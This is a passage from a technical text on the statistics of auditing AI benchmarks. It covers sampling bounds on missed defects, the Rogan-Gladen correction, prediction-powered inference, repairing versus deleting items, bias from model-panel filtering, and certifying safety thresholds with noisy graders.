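Suppose the experts review 100 unflagged items for $1,000 and find no defects. Estimated recall is then 100%, but this is far from certain. If 3% of the unflagged items were defective, a sample of 100 would still contain no defects about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit on the defect rate is therefore $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ items, or 3% here. At that rate, the audit would have missed about 26 defects and recall would be only 65%. If the experts find one defect, the estimate is about nine missed, but anything from one to 47 is plausible.

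To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to check about 214 items and find no defects. If the audit missed 12 defects, a sample of that size would contain three of them on average, so the test would probably fail.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem with model-labelled job postings. The model misses 55% of the postings it should find, but a random sample of 250 contains only about 18 of these misses, and the accuracy of the corrected result depends almost entirely on them.

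An auditor can use the model's confidence to improve the sample. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) divide a model's answers into groups by its stated confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The confidence values don't have to be accurate, because they only determine the groups. In a simulation with 200 expert labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they took the same number of answers from every group, but 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to group size.

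### Ranking models

After experts confirm and delete the 48 defects, 952 items remain, 12 of them defective. Let $W=12/952$ be the defective share. The gap between two models' scores is a weighted average of their gaps on sound and defective items:

$$G=(1-W)\,G_{\text{sound}}+W\,G_{\text{defective}}.$$

The gap between the models on the defective items can't exceed 100 percentage points, so those items contribute at most $W$, or 1.3 points, to the overall gap. If one model leads by more than that, it also leads on the sound items. In other words, a model that leads by 13 correct answers still leads after any 12 items are removed.

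Repairing the 12 items instead of deleting them doubles the limit to 2.5 points. In the worst case, the leader matched all 12 wrong keys and its rival answered all 12 items correctly, so repairing the keys takes 12 marks from the leader and gives 12 to the rival.

Before the audit, a lead had to exceed 6 points for deletion or 12 for repair. A team that doesn't know how many defects its audit missed should use the upper limit estimated from its sample. If that limit is 26 defects, a lead has to exceed 2.7 points for deletion or 5.5 for repair.

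Many comparisons don't need more precision than this. If two models score about 80% on 952 items and their mistakes are independent, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 3.6 points at the usual 95% level. The margin is smaller when the models tend to miss the same items, but it can still be larger than 1.3 points. In that case, paying $8,280 to find the last 12 defects would change little. A full review is easier to justify when several leading models are within a point of each other and the benchmark is large enough to separate them.

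### Estimating the defect rate

The check flags 14.2% of the items, more than twice the true defect rate of 6%. If the auditor knows $r$ and $f$, the equation for the flagged share can be solved for $d$:

$$d=\frac{p-f}{r-f}=\frac{0.142-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=6\%.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when $r$ equals $f$, because the check then flags defective and sound items equally often and provides no information about the defect rate.

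When defects are rare, the estimate depends heavily on $f$. If the auditor assumes that $f$ is 8%, the estimate is 8.6%, and at 12% it is 3.2%. Raising or lowering the assumed recall by ten points only moves the estimate to 5.3% or 7%.

The same sensitivity appears in practice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, with 87.1% recall and a 3.2% false-alarm rate. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but leaves 20% almost unchanged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false-alarm rate for one dataset is based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates are negative. The correction also can't help when a check flags nothing, as happened with a batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026) in which people confirmed 23 defects.

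The correction can work even when the labelled items have a different defect rate from the benchmark. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it only requires $r$ and $f$ to be the same in both. In the version of the example with 30% defective items, the check flags 31%, and the same formula corrects this to 30%. However, a new benchmark may contain different kinds of defect, which would change $r$.

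#### When calibration costs more than it saves

Measuring $r$ and $f$ requires expert labels, and experts could use the same time to estimate the defect rate directly from a random sample. Choi and colleagues compare the two approaches. For equal precision, the number of labels needed for the direct sample, divided by the number needed for the correction, is

$$\eta=\frac{d(1-d)\,(r-f)^2}{\left[d\sqrt{r(1-r)}+(1-d)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}.$$

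The correction saves labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. In the example $\eta$ is 0.30, so the correction needs more than three times as many labels as auditing without it. It therefore doesn't save money at any expert price, even if model inspection is free. To save any labels, the check would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 3% of sound items, instead of 10%.

When $\eta$ is above 1, the correction is cheaper once an expert label costs more than

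$$c_e^*=\frac{c_m\,p(1-p)}{(r-f)^2\,d(1-d)\,\bigl(1-1/\sqrt{\eta}\bigr)^2}.$$

If $f$ is 1%, this is about $3.30, so the correction would save money at $10 per review. The formula omits the cost of finding enough defective items to measure recall, which can be high when only 6% of items are defective.

Choi and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Only six of the 56 pairs reduced the number of expert labels needed, with break-even prices between $0.09 and $21.55 per label. No pair did so on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

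#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many model judgements with a few expert ones without estimating $r$ and $f$ separately. For a fixed set of $N$ items, let $f_i$ be 1 if the model flags item $i$ and 0 otherwise. Experts review a random $n$ of the items, and $Y_j$ is 1 if they find item $j$ defective. The estimate is

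$$\hat d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-Y_j).$$

The first term is the share of items the model flags overall. The second is how much the model overstates the defect rate on the reviewed items. Suppose experts find seven defects in 100 reviewed items, while the model flags 16 of the same items. The model overstates the rate by nine percentage points, so the estimate is 14.2% − 9% = 5.2%.

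This estimate is right on average however poor the model is, but it can be less precise than ignoring the model. In the example, the standard error with 100 reviews is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the experts alone. The model misjudges 106 of the 1,000 items (94 false alarms and 12 misses), and only 60 items are defective, so its mistakes add more variation than its correct judgments remove.

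A rule in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) takes price into account as well. For yes-or-no labels, this kind of estimate is worth using only if the share of misjudged items is below

$$\frac{c_e}{c_e+c_m}\,d(1-d),$$

which is 5.5% here. The check misjudges 10.6%, so a team that only wants the defect rate should spend everything on experts. If the check misjudged just 2%, the best plan would have experts review about 13% of the items the model inspects.

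A later version, PPI++, gives the model's judgements a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat d=\bar Y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}}).$$

The bars denote averages. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.32, and the estimate is 7% + 0.32 × (14.2% − 16%) = 6.4%. The reviewed sample has a slightly higher share of flagged items than the whole benchmark, so it probably has a slightly higher share of defects too, and the method lowers the estimate to adjust for this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no method of this kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$.

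The standard error falls to 2.0 points, the same as for 126 expert reviews without the model. That saves 26 reviews, worth $260, but having the model inspect all 1,000 items costs $300. The method is worthwhile only if the team was going to run the model anyway, for instance to find defects.

In that case, a simpler design works well. Experts review all 142 flagged items and a random 100 of the unflagged ones, which costs $2,720 including the model. The standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 if the team spent the whole budget on reviewing randomly chosen items. The team also gets a list of 48 defects to fix.

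Most uses of this correction in AI evaluation so far estimate model scores instead of defect rates. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and found that human votes alone would have given more precise estimates than correcting any of the judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, correcting GPT-4.1-mini was already more precise than using human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences only 68% of the time on LMArena, Chatbot Arena's successor. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree.

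Other methods adapt as the labels arrive. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes one that goes back to human labels if the automatic rater is too inaccurate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses model judgements to guide which items people check, and its intervals stay valid even if the auditor stops as soon as they are narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking it and decides when to stop based on what it shows.

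### Deleting or repairing items

Precision matters most when a team acts on flags without reviewing them. Suppose it replaces the answer key of every flagged item with the model's answer. Even if all 48 real defects get the right key, the 94 sound items now have wrong ones, and the benchmark has 106 defects instead of 60. If a share $g$ of the repairs to defective items succeed, automatic repair improves the benchmark only when

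$$\text{precision}>\frac{1}{1+g}.$$

If $g$ is 80%, precision has to exceed 56%. For datasets with two possible labels, reversing a wrong label always corrects it, so precision only has to exceed 50%. Of the four factual-consistency datasets, only BEGIN had precision above 50%.

Deleting a sound item does less harm than breaking it. If the 94 false alarms were a random selection, losing them would widen the margin of error on a model's score by about 5%. But sound items are expensive to replace. Reviewing the flags costs $1,420 and saves 94 of them, so it pays off if each item is worth more than about $15.

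A stricter check also helps. If it finds half of the defects and wrongly flags only 2% of sound items, 30 of its 49 flags are real, and precision rises from 34% to 61%. Finding each of those 30 defects costs $26, including expert review. Reviewing the other 93 flags from the original check would find 18 more defects at $52 each.

### When the flagging models are also ranked

False alarms from a model-answer check are sound items that the models in the check got wrong, so deleting them raises those models' scores.

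Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sound items, and models A, B and C each miss 200, independently of one another. An auditor deletes the 40 items that A and B both miss. A and B now miss 160 of 960 items and score 83.3%, while C, whose answers were not used in the audit, still scores 80%, even though all three models are equally good. In practice, C would probably share some of A and B's mistakes, so its score would rise a little too.

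Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studies the opposite rule, where benchmark developers delete questions that models answer correctly in order to keep the benchmark hard. MMLU-Pro, for example, dropped questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Li proves that a model's own vote can't raise its score under such a rule, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The result reverses when an auditor deletes the items a panel fails, so a member's own vote can't lower its score.

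The effect is smaller on larger panels. In Li's simulations with MMLU-Pro's rule, a member lost 6.5 points on a panel of eight and 1.0 on a panel of 64. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, the loss was 4.1 points with eight members and 0.4 with 96. Scoring members on fresh answers reduced the loss but didn't remove it. When members voted with their answers to one prompt format and Li scored their answers to another, about a third of the loss remained.

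Related models can be affected too. Four of the eight votes used to filter MMLU-Pro's questions came from Llama-2 models. Li compared models on the questions MMLU-Pro kept and on the original MMLU, and found 36 clear ranking reversals. In every one, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2. Human review after the filtering may explain part of this, since Li couldn't separate its effect from that of the models' votes.

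*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical-safety benchmark, reports no systematic advantage for the model families that helped filter its questions. Claude Sonnet 4, which helped filter them, scored below Claude Opus 4.1, which did not. This is weak evidence, because Opus may be the safer model. Li's comparison is more informative because it changes the panel while keeping the scored model the same.

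A strict voting rule limits the bias. In the twelve-model check of MMLU, at most six of the 69 flags were false alarms. The models answered 5,406 questions, so deleting all 69 flagged questions would have given them an undeserved gain of at most about 0.1 points. If the rule is looser, an auditor can limit the bias by having experts confirm each defect before deleting the item, or by flagging items with one group of models and ranking only models unrelated to that group.

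### Safety thresholds

A developer may decide to release a model only if it fails fewer than 2% of the items in a safety benchmark. The worst defects are then graders that accept harmful responses, because nobody has a reason to investigate a false pass. A grader that rejects a safe response may delay a release, but somebody will probably investigate the failure and find the mistake.

Suppose the 952 remaining items are a safety benchmark and the 12 missed defects let every response pass. A model that fails 12 other items has a measured failure rate of 1.3%. If it also gave harmful responses to the 12 defective items, its true rate is 2.5%, above the 2% threshold. To rule this out, the measured rate plus the share of missed defects must be below 2%, which allows at most seven measured failures.

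If the team's only evidence about missed defects is that a sample of 100 unflagged items contained none, up to 26 defects may remain, or 2.7% of the benchmark. Even a perfect score could not then guarantee a failure rate below 2%. The team needs a larger sample or a full review, and $690 per defect may then be cheap. It should also have experts read a sample of the responses that passed.

An automatic grader's ordinary mistakes also make it harder to prove that a model meets a safety threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, and limits the probability of wrongly certifying it, for example to 5%. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of responses are harmful. If exactly 5% were harmful, the grader would flag 13.5%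 of all responses.

The cutoff has to be lower to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader. It is 11.2% with 10,000 graded responses and grader error rates estimated from 50 harmful and 450 safe responses that people have labelled. A model would typically need a true failure rate below about 1.7% to pass. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 4.2% would be low enough.
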